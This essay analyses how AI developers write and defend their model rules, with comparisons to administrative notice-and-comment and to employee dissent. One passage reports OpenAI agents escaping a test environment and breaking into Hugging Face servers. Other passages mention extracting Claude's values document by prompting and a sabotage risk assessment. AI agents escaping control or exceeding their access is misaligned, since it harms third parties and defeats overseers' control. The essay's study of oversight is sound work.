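Harel's stronger reply, which Estlund discusses, is that a vote can be fair to everyone who takes part and still fail to address the claim of someone whose rights are in dispute. If your neighbour denies owing you $500, a fair vote of the whole street won't satisfy you, because you want somebody to look at the receipt. This is right about debts, where everybody accepts the rule and only the facts are in doubt, but Waldron is concerned with cases where people disagree about the rule itself.

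Hickey uses republican political theory to ask whether judicial review can be defended as legitimate, and not just as a way to get just results. Republicans in this sense, such as the philosopher Philip Pettit, think that citizens need both elections and ways to contest decisions. On this view, a person's vote helps to choose a rule for everyone, and a hearing lets her object to what the rule does to her.

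That seems a good reason to give people a hearing and an answer, but it doesn't show that judges should have the last word. When British courts find that an Act of Parliament violates human rights, they can publish their reasons and declare the law incompatible with those rights. The person who complained gets an answer, but the law stays in force unless Parliament or ministers change it.

### Having a say too late

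Psychologists have come close to running Kaplow's test. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley asked 179 students to do a scheduling task for which an experimenter set a target. Some students gave their opinions before the experimenter chose the target. Others gave their opinions after he had announced the target, when they could no longer change it, and the rest gave no opinions.

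Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who had no chance to speak. The students' sense of control explained only part of the benefit of speaking.

The result suggests that people do value a hearing for reasons other than winning, contrary to what Kaplow suspected. It is also a problem for anyone who treats a sense of fairness as proof of legitimacy. Solum would say that the students who spoke too late had no real hearing, because nothing they said could have made a difference, yet they still felt better about the procedure. Bea might feel better too if her judge phoned her after sending his order and listened kindly for ten minutes, but he would still have taken away her tables without considering her side.

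The students may have been responding reasonably to politeness, since asking for someone's opinion late is more polite than never asking. But politeness doesn't give a judge authority, and a questionnaire about fairness may not distinguish politeness from authority. The stakes were also low, and people who stood to lose their homes might be angrier about a hearing that came too late.

Research on real disputes gives similar grounds for caution. In another 1990 study, Lind and different colleagues interviewed people who had brought or defended injury claims. Whether they thought the procedure was fair had little to do with how much was paid or how long the case took. People's sense of fairness can also mislead in the other direction, since losers sometimes reject a good procedure because they lost.

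Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed 45 sets of data on how people react to decisions. Fair results mattered more than fair procedures for people's satisfaction with the decision, but fair procedures mattered more for their opinion of the institution that made it. Procedures had the largest effect on people's reactions when the results were bad. Officials who plan an unpopular decision therefore have the most to gain from appearing to listen, whether or not they intend to listen. Solum warns that authorities can manipulate or deceive people into believing in their legitimacy.

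The timing of a judge's decision is better evidence of a ruling's legitimacy than the loser's feelings. If the judge had decided before the loser spoke, her satisfaction is little evidence that he had the right to bind her. If he was still undecided, the next thing to check is whether his reasons address her main argument. It also helps to know how often hearings change judges' minds, though a low rate may only mean that most of the arguments were bad.

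## Could public comment make AI developers answer objections to their rules?

The same two checks apply to a company that asks the public about its rules: whether it had already decided when people commented, and whether its published reasons address what they said. US government agencies face both checks whenever they make a rule, because a court can overturn the rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. AI developers have begun to collect outsiders' views on their behaviour documents, but nobody can make the developers reply to them.

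### How the companies write their rules

Anthropic published the current constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it to train them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and acknowledges external reviewers as well as colleagues. It is about 20,000 words long (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026, *Scaling Laws*). Anthropic calls it the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude and aims to keep its other guidance consistent with it (Anthropic, *Claude's Constitution* web page).

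The public had no official draft to comment on, but an unofficial text leaked. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss, late in 2025, got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to output a long description of its own values, which it had absorbed in training. Amanda Askell, one of the lead authors, quickly confirmed that Anthropic used the document. The leak accidentally gave outsiders some weeks to criticise it before the official text appeared.

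Anthropic has also asked for opinions by invitation. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes talks with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The Cosmos Institute reports that some participants received bound copies of the constitution, and that several thought the design imitated scripture. The bound copies suggest that this version was already finished, though the participants' views may shape the next one.

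Consulting Claude about the rules is stranger than consulting people. The rules govern Claude more directly than anyone else, and it may find contradictions in them that human readers miss. But Anthropic trained it on earlier statements of its values, so its agreement is weak evidence that the rules are right.

OpenAI develops its Model Spec through a more open process, at least for employees. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can comment or propose changes, dozens of people have written some of the text, and staff from many departments approve the final version. Changes regularly come from public feedback, as well as from problems found in testing, new safety policies and new products. OpenAI also writes the Spec mainly for people, so that they can debate it, whereas Anthropic writes the constitution mainly for Claude.

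The latest version of the Spec, dated 29 October 2026, arranges its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the change was made because models need to use good judgment where their instructions run out. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that OpenAI retired most of its detailed guidance on style, wrote new guidance on context and oversight, and admitted that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. OpenAI is also asking the public where they disagree with the new balance, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

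Five days later, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) published a detailed response, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, which compared the old and new versions and objected to several changes. For example, the principle that a model should control the side effects of its actions used to be at the "root" level, which users and developers can't override. Now a user can override it. The entry he quotes from OpenAI's changelog records this in one line and gives no reason. He also complained that OpenAI had retired a section headed "love humanity" as though it were a matter of style.

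OpenAI is free to ignore these objections, but a US agency would probably have had to answer the one about side effects.

### Notice and comment, step by step

Congress set out the agencies' procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, and judges have since made it stricter.

1. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Courts generally expect it to disclose the main studies and data behind the proposal too.
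2. Anyone may send written comments, usually for a month or two.
3. The agency considers the comments and may revise the rule. If the new version goes beyond what readers of the proposal could have expected, it must ask for comments again.
4. It publishes the final rule with an explanation that answers the significant comments. Roughly, a comment is significant if it would give the agency a reason to change the rule, supposing it were correct.
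5. People whom the rule harms can sue. If the agency ignored a significant comment, a court can set the rule aside as "arbitrary", or leave it in force while the agency writes the missing answer.

The Act requires only a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. Judges derived the duty to answer comments largely from that phrase. In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), for instance, a federal appeals court refused to enforce a rule that required fish smokers to heat their fish enough to prevent botulism. Producers had commented that the heat would make smoked whitefish impossible to sell. The Food and Drug Administration never replied, and it hadn't shown them the scientific data it relied on. The court held that the agency couldn't leave such an important question unanswered, but didn't decide that the producers were right.

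### A plan for 23 states

*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) shows how much can depend on a few sentences in a comment. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to stop states from polluting the air of states downwind. It rejected many states' own plans and proposed a single federal plan, whose final version covered 23 states. To set requirements for factories and power stations, the EPA looked for the point beyond which spending more on pollution controls would do little more to improve the air downwind.

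Some commenters warned that the EPA might have been wrong to reject some of the states' own plans. They argued that if those states dropped out, the EPA would have to reassess the federal plan. The EPA responded by adding a clause that would keep the plan in force for whichever states were left. Courts then put many of the rejections on hold, and 12 states fell outside the plan. Those states were responsible for over 70% of the emissions it was meant to reduce.

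Five justices suspended the plan for the states and companies that had challenged it, while their lawsuit continued. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the EPA had probably failed to answer a significant comment, because its new clause established that the plan would continue with fewer states but did not explain why the same controls would still be worth their cost.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting with three colleagues, doubted that anyone had made the objection clearly enough to deserve an answer. She also thought the EPA's calculation probably didn't depend on how many states took part, since it used national figures for what each kind of equipment costs. And the Clean Air Act lets courts overturn a rule for a procedural mistake only if the mistake probably made a difference to it. She accused the majority of acting in haste in a highly technical case. (Gorsuch's opinion, as first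 released, referred several times to nitrous oxide, which is laughing gas, where it meant nitrogen oxides.)

Barrett's objection seems strong. If judges read comments generously after the event, a company that wants to delay a rule can send thousands of pages and later find a sentence the agency didn't answer. The duty to answer comments did eventually lead the EPA to publish a fuller explanation, in December 2024, of why its requirements for each state didn't depend on those for the others. By then the plan had been on hold for months, and the next administration soon announced that it would abandon the plan.

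### Who comments, and who gets an answer

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), compared almost 1,700 comments with what agencies did to more than 30 rules between 1994 and 2001. More than half of the comments came from businesses. The agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted. Businesses may have sent better evidence, which would make the pattern less alarming but would still leave the agencies with poor information about everyone else.

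Much of the influence on a rule comes before the public can comment on it. In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. Before proposing a rule, the agency had on average 84 informal contacts with industry and fewer than one with public interest groups. Industry also sent 81% of the later comments. An agency has usually made most of its choices by the time it publishes a detailed proposal, so having to justify them may come too late to improve its thinking.

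A comment period on the Model Spec would probably attract businesses that build products on OpenAI's models, rival developers, and a few devoted critics. A teenager who confides in ChatGPT would not send a comment, nor would a person another user is trying to defraud.

Large numbers of comments don't solve this. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest, and received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted 8.5 million of them in favour of repeal, many in the names of real people who hadn't agreed, and one college student had generated 7.7 million against it.

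In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld most of the FCC's repeal of net neutrality rules, but a few specific objections led the court to order the agency to reconsider three points. One was the effect on emergency services, which Santa Clara County and other local authorities had raised. The FCC reconsidered the points in 2020 and kept its decision.

AI makes comments easier to write. In 2019, when language models were far weaker, a Harvard undergraduate used one to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's plans for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Before he withdrew them, they made up more than half of all the comments submitted, and people he tested could not tell them from human ones. This would be less of a problem if developers had to answer comments than if they counted them as votes, because a thousand copies of an argument need only one reply, and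 AI can sort the copies. It would be harder to handle a thousand different objections that were all plausible but mostly worthless.

The Act also lets agencies skip the procedure when they have "good cause", for instance because comments would be unnecessary. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to use this exception to repeal rules that conflict with any of ten Supreme Court decisions. One of these was *Ohio v. EPA*, a case about an agency's failure to answer comments, which thus became a ground for repealing rules without taking comments. A month earlier, the Department of Health and Human Services had dropped its 1971 policy of taking comments on rules about grants and benefits even when the Act didn't require it.

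### What OpenAI asked a thousand people

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes the company's largest attempt to bring public opinion into the Model Spec. Researchers recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. They didn't read the Spec. Each saw five to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, chosen because reasonable people might disagree about the best reply. They ranked four replies to each request, explained their choices, and scored or wrote criteria for a good reply.

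To compare these rankings with the Spec, the researchers had an AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that another model might interpret it differently. If the researchers counted pairs of replies, random rankings would have produced 50% agreement.

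Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The researchers turned them into proposed changes in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording and tested whether it increased agreement. In the other, a researcher drafted changes after reading the participants' answers, and a model checked whether their explanations supported each change. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and set others aside.

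OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the exercise, gives the wording of one change, which resolved an ambiguity without changing the principle. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't manipulate people by exploiting the characteristics of an individual or group. The new wording allowed political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", kept the limit on manipulation, and added that this applied to any politician, party or campaign.

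OpenAI turned down two more ambitious proposals, both also reported in LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people or groups. OpenAI refused because of the risk of individualised political targeting on a large scale. Many also wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had no objection in principle, but wanted to do more research and build safeguards first. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would get erotica in December, but the company then postponed it.

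The reason for refusing tailored political content is good but easy to miss when judging a single reply. A letter to one voter looks harmless until the model writes ten million of them, each exploiting information about its reader. But participants had no chance to respond to this reason, and OpenAI didn't ask them whether even the wording it adopted expressed what they had meant.

### Why a ranking is not an objection

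A trade union organiser who wants a letter about a health bill for Spanish-speaking nurses might, in a survey, rank a tailored letter first and a general one third. The researchers would learn that she preferred the tailored letter, but not why. She may have liked it because it was tailored or because it was shorter.

In a comment on the rule, she could argue that it stops her from reaching nurses in their own language but does nothing about a campaign that trains its own model. She could suggest allowing letters tailored to a language or occupation but not to one person's fears. OpenAI could reply that it can't tell her from an impostor, and she could point out that a limit on volume would catch the impostor. She might be wrong, but she would be challenging the reason for the rule, so OpenAI couldn't answer her just by repeating the rule. If she submitted a ranking instead, it would shift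 an average slightly and give OpenAI no argument to answer.

The participants' written explanations come closer to argument. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published them as about 15,000 criteria for judging replies to 986 requests. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context.

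The full dataset contains both criteria, but a shorter version keeps at most four popular and compatible criteria for each request and omits these two. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among the participants. A judge would normally start with the conflict between the two criteria. The participants couldn't argue about it with each other because nobody saw what the others had written.

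OpenAI was also less likely to adopt changes from public input when the rule had a higher level of authority. That is sensible for rules about weapons, where the public lacks the necessary knowledge. But it means public input counted least where users have the least choice. A user who dislikes a default can often ask for something else, whereas her only remedy against the highest rules is to persuade the company.

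### Consultation and authority

In 2023, Anthropic tried something closer to drafting. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow. In this experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, people voted on one another's statements and could add their own. They produced 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

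The researchers turned the popular statements into a "public" constitution. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, and it put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. A model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's version and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

Anthropic didn't adopt the whole public constitution, but in 2024 it added one principle from the project, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. People outside the company therefore helped write one of its rules, which is a greater effect than most surveys have. But Anthropic decided whether to use the principle, and it has since replaced that list of principles with the 2026 constitution.

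The legal scholar Gilad Abiri objected in 2026 that consultation is not authorisation. Authorising a rule means giving a permission that one could have refused, whereas consultation only supplies information, which the company can use or discard. No improvement to the survey would turn it into authorisation, because the thousand participants could not have said no to the Model Spec, and nobody had chosen them to speak for everyone else.

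The objection is right, and it applies to notice and comment too. Commenters don't authorise the EPA's rules. The agency gets its powers from Congress, which voters elect, and the comment procedure disciplines how it uses them. A company that copied the procedure would get the discipline but not the authority. It might reply that its customers authorise the rules by choosing the product, but the rules also affect people who didn't choose it, such as someone a user is trying to defraud. Consultation can still be useful without conferring authority. Patrick Thompson's lawyers didn't authorise the Supreme Court either, but the Court's opinion included their list of statutes.

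### Why the companies keep the last word

OpenAI's strongest reason for keeping the final decision is that participants saw one request at a time, so, as OpenAI observes, they could not weigh erotica against children's safety or judge whether a model can reliably work out what a user intends. Fuller would have called this a polycentric problem and left it to managers. The FCC's experience is another reason, since a company that promised to obey its commenters would let whoever could produce the most comments decide its rules.

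OpenAI also tries to keep the Spec no more than about three months ahead of how its models behave, and a two-month comment period would use up most of that time. The company is responsible for the consequences of its rules, too. If a rule chosen by survey participants helped someone commit a crime, the victims would sue OpenAI.

These are good arguments against letting the public decide. They are much weaker against replying to comments, because an agency that replies still makes the final decision. The point about time has some force against both, but OpenAI could change a default quickly and take comments afterwards, and keep the slower procedure for the few rules that nobody can override.

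### An objection to the constitution

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI but was speaking for himself, published *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* in the same month as the constitution. He admired much of the constitution but thought it relied too heavily on the model's own judgment. He saw one advantage of rules as letting people read and argue about them before a case comes up.

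The constitution had already answered part of this objection. It acknowledges that rules are more transparent and predictable, and that they make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly. But it argues that rules fail in situations nobody foresaw, and that a rigid rule can teach a model the wrong lesson. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself from blame than about the people it talks to.

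That explains why judgment might make Claude behave better, but it does less to answer Barak's concern about who gets to debate the choices. In March, OpenAI made a similar point about its Spec, arguing that people can't debate what a model should refuse if the only rule is to be helpful and safe. Anthropic could fairly respond that 20,000 words of explanation give critics more to attack than a list of bare rules would.

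The closest thing to a continuation seems to be a talk that one of the constitution's lead authors gave at Yale Law School that same month. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) discussed documents of this kind and took questions, but told his audience that he was speaking for himself, not for Anthropic. Barak had likewise said that he was not speaking for OpenAI. Two well-informed people can argue usefully in this way without either company having to give an answer and stand by it.

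### The five conditions

Motivated opponents already exist. Barak works for a competitor, and Mowshowitz went through a long list of amendments that most readers would skip. The survey participants had nothing to win and never saw the rule, so they were not motivated opponents. A company chooses the reviewers and clergy it invites, though they may still be frank.

The public can see only part of the record. OpenAI released the participants' answers, so anyone can check its account of what they wanted. It has not opened up in the same way the internal review where it weighed the risks that led it to reject the most popular proposals. A commenter who thinks the danger of political targeting is exaggerated has no evidence to examine, like the fish smokers who never saw the data on botulism.

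Critics post their objections for anyone to read, but neither company has a duty to answer them, so the companies publish finished documents that give reasons without showing which objections they considered. When an outsider sends her objection through a feedback form, the public can't see the objection either.

An AI developer that doesn't answer objections mostly risks embarrassment. Customers could leave, but few people choose a chatbot based on how its developer handles public comments. Regulators might act if a company's models broke its published rules, but they would be punishing the violation, not the company's failure to justify the rules.

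A company could partly bind itself by promising not to change any rule users can't override until it had published the proposal, waited 30 days and answered the serious objections by name. It could still break that promise, but critics would find a broken promise easier to prove than a badly considered rule. OpenAI could begin without a new procedure by publishing a paragraph explaining why users may now override the principle on side effects.

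## Can a company's own staff argue against its rules?

When OpenAI let users override the principle on side effects, some of its employees may have thought this was a mistake. Any who did were better placed to argue against it than a blogger who found one line in a changelog, because they could read the internal discussion and ask colleagues how the models behave. But they depend on the company whose rule they would be attacking.

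A company can get internal criticism by assigning people to find faults, as with a red team, or by listening to employees who think a rule is wrong. Assigned critics have permission to object, but they may privately agree with the rule and stop when the assignment ends. Employees who sincerely disagree don't need an assignment to object, and they may continue after their manager wants them to stop.

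### Does the critic have to mean it?

Mill wanted opposing arguments to come from people who believe them, and psychologists have since tested whether that matters. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissenters with people playing devil's advocate. In one version, the rest of the group knew that the devil's advocate held the position he was arguing. In another they knew that he didn't, and in a third they didn't know his view. The sincere dissenter stimulated solutions to the problem better than all three. The role itself seems to have made the devil's advocate less effective, since he did worse even when he believed what he was saying and everyone knew it.

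Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes a similar experiment about how much compensation to award. Each participant read comments that she thought came from other people, but the experimenters had written them in advance. Two of these people agreed with her that the award should be low, and in some versions a third argued for a high one. The experimenters told some participants that this was his true opinion and others that they had asked him to play devil's advocate, but his arguments were identical. Participants then listed their thoughts, and the researchers counted how many were original and how many paraphrased the comments. Nemeth and colleagues report that in earlier work of this kind, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for what they already believed.

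Nemeth says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that people can't argue with someone who is pretending. A sincere dissenter might change her mind, so it is worth trying to persuade her, and people who try may discover that their reasons are weaker than they thought.

Older research is more favourable to devil's advocates, because it mostly compared them with no critic at all. In a typical experiment, some people received an expert's plan and others received the same plan with a critique. Charles Schwenk combined the results of such experiments in 1990 and, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that groups also did better when the critic offered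 a rival plan than when they relied on the expert alone.

Groups that agree tend to look for information supporting the option they already favour. In 2002 Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey tested whether real dissent and a devil's advocate reduce this bias, using 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Including someone who really preferred another option reduced it more than a devil's advocate did, though a devil's advocate still seems to be better than no critic.

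The people in these experiments didn't have to keep working together for years afterwards. De Dreu and Weingart's analysis of team research found that teams with more disagreement about their work tended to perform worse. This may be because failing teams have more to argue about, but a company still can't assume that every argument will improve its rules. It would be sensible to look first for employees who already disagree with a rule, and to appoint a critic only if nobody does, much as the Supreme Court appoints a lawyer when no party will defend a ruling.

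### Testing the model and testing the rule

AI developers use "red team" mainly for people who attack a model. Suppose a red-teamer tricks a model into writing the tailored political letters that OpenAI decided not to allow. The company learns that the model can be made to break the rule, but not whether the rule is fair to the union organiser and her nurses.

In its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic aims to make its internal red team better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding them. This is useful work, but it doesn't involve questioning the rules.

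*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the rules themselves. Zhang and colleagues drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations. AI models then wrote requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one, a user wants a punchy paragraph, with no caveats, promising the board that moving to cloud computing will cut costs by 50%. A model that does exactly what he asks may harm his business. Adding versions that leaned towards one value or the other brought the total to more than 410,000 requests.

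The researchers gave requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and had an AI model score how far each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. They counted disagreement as high when the standard deviation of the scores was 1.5 or more. If six models score 6 and six score 3, the standard deviation is 1.5. Most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of 300,000 requests.

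Zhang and colleagues then asked three AI judges whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. The judges found a problem with all five answers only 0.7% of the time when the models gave similar answers, but 9.7% of the time when the models disagreed most. If five models try very different replies and none complies, perhaps no reply could. For example, a user may ask for information that has a legitimate research use but could also be dangerous. Refusing breaks the instruction to assume good intentions, and answering breaks the safety rules.

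That inference is plausible, but all five models might also have learned the same bad habit from a clear rule. The judges were not very reliable either. Any two agreed between 68% and 77% of the time, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues regard much of this disagreement as further evidence that the Spec is ambiguous. That seems right for the examples they give, though some of the disagreement may be ordinary error.

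A 2026 successor, *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, analyzes the text of the Spec directly. Its system extracts individual rules, groups related ones and uses a language model to look for conflicts between them. The researchers checked the results by hand and confirmed five inconsistencies in OpenAI's Model Spec. That is far fewer than 70,000, but each is a pair of passages that anyone can look up, so OpenAI would find them harder to dismiss.

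*Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict or are vague, the annotators and algorithms that rank a model's answers have to decide what those principles require. In doing so, they make part of the rule themselves, and nobody publishes their reasons.

### Why a contradiction is not an objection

In one of the requests, a homeschooling parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. An OpenAI model supplied a detailed list of other topics. One AI judge found that this complied with the Spec because nothing on the list was false. Another found it inaccurate because it deliberately left out two well-established theories.

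OpenAI could remove the ambiguity with one sentence saying either that such omissions count as inaccuracy or that they don't. Either sentence would pass the stress test. A biology teacher would prefer the first, and might argue that the children will need to understand evolution at college and have no say in the matter. The parent might reply that choosing what to teach is her job. They disagree about which value should take priority, and a consistency check can't settle that.

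A rule can also be clear and still be bad. If the Spec required models always to favour a paying customer over a bystander, twelve models might all respond the same way in every case. Stress tests can still help a critic who has a case to make, because they supply examples the drafters didn't think of, but someone has to want the rule changed in a particular direction.

### Anthropic publishes an internal review

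In the best-known example of a developer publishing internal criticism, Anthropic released a risk report in October 2025 with two reviews, one of them by its own staff. The report, announced in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might act against its developers' wishes in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review for the Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in Anthropic's safety work. METR, an independent organisation, wrote the other.

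According to Anthropic (2025), the authors finished their main draft on 20 August and sent it to both sets of reviewers. Anthropic let the reviewers read the passages it removed from the public version and asked them whether the redactions were appropriate. The reviewers also saw evidence that isn't in the report. The authors then edited the report in response and finished it on 26 October. The edits clarified the existing situation and did not add new safeguards to make it look better.

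Both reviews accepted the overall risk assessment but doubted some of the arguments and evidence behind it. In a court this would be a concurrence, an opinion by a judge who agrees with the result but not with all of the reasons. Bowman and colleagues write that drafting the report and working with the reviewers led them to substantially revise their account of how a model might cause harm, and supported changes in training meant to make the models' written reasoning more trustworthy. They don't separate the two teams' contributions, so it is hard to tell how much the internal critics achieved on their own.

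Their reply to the remaining criticism is much less detailed. They say they largely agree with the reviews, don't endorse every concern, and could have settled some disagreements with more time. They decided to publish anyway because the subject was urgent. But they don't say in the announcement which concerns they rejected, or why. A reader who finds a worrying point in the internal review can't tell from the announcement whether they have a good answer to it, accept it, or ran out of time. They could have fixed this by writing a few sentences on each rejected concern, even without reaching consensus.

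The stakes were also low because Opus 4 had not reached the level of capability at which Anthropic's policy would have required an argument of this kind, so a hostile review would not have blocked anything. And the reviewers were judging a factual assessment, not whether one of Anthropic's rules was wise. Still, outsiders could read both a company's case and its own employees' criticism of it, which is rare.

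The current policy requires a risk report every three to six months, and the drafters must seek internal feedback on its possible weaknesses. The feedback goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, and they decide whether the assessment is good enough. It also goes to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. The policy requires published external reviews in some circumstances. Anthropic published its own staff's feedback in the earlier pilot, but the current procedure for risk reports doesn't require it to do so.

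### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. At the start of October, news broke that OpenAI had fired both of them and a third member of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang.

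OpenAI fired three safety researchers over what it called a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, the company said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose what each researcher had done.

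Each of the three gave a different account of the firings. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email. Their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says she had received this access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. When she later opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and he believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety before its short-term interests.

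*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democratic members of Congress took up the case at the end of October. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an outside safety group. The three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

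Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, even if they work on safety, and an employer may have legal reasons not to publish accusations against individuals. Disappearing messages could be a sign of concealment or an ordinary privacy setting.

The three researchers fear that their dismissals will silence their former colleagues, and this could happen even if they were guilty. If employees don't know what the three did wrong, they also don't know what is safe to do, and the cautious ones will avoid outside experts altogether. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with outside experts, which would help even if every accusation were true. So far, most of the evidence that staff are being deterred comes from the people OpenAI fired, who have an interest in the matter, but frightened employees are unlikely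 to give interviews.

The three are the sort of employees a company would need to argue against its rules, because they know the models in detail and are willing to disagree. However, none of them lost their job for writing a memo against a rule in the Model Spec.

The lawmakers' letter, citing The New York Times, also says that two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The employees got an answer, but nobody outside the company could examine it until after the break-in.

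Employees who give up on internal argument can resign in public. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI were racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Those two evidently felt safe doing so. But employees who resign lose the access that made their criticism valuable, and Coxon can no longer read the next draft of Anthropic's rules.

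### Judges' tenure and employees' contracts

US federal judges normally serve for life, and Congress can't cut their pay. So Scalia could point out the weaknesses in Ginsburg's argument in June and return to the Court in October. But an American employer can usually fire an employee at any time, for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Korbak described a security guard taking his badge and walking him out of the building.

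Many employees also own shares in the company, a financial interest that would disqualify a judge. An objection that delays a product may cost them money. In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned because of doubts about safety, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

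Anthropic now promises in its policy not to use non-disparagement clauses in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. If an agreement does contain such a clause, staff may disclose that it exists. Employees can also report suspected violations of the policy, anonymously if they wish. They can choose among several recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer and, if the complaint is about that officer, a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the person from retaliation and to update the board every quarter. These arrangements are sensible, but the company wrote them and can change them.

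Laws are harder to change than company policies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger. The employee must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, or that it has broken the law. The employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports and keep the person who made the report informed about their response. An older California law protects employees in general who report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency or a supervisor.

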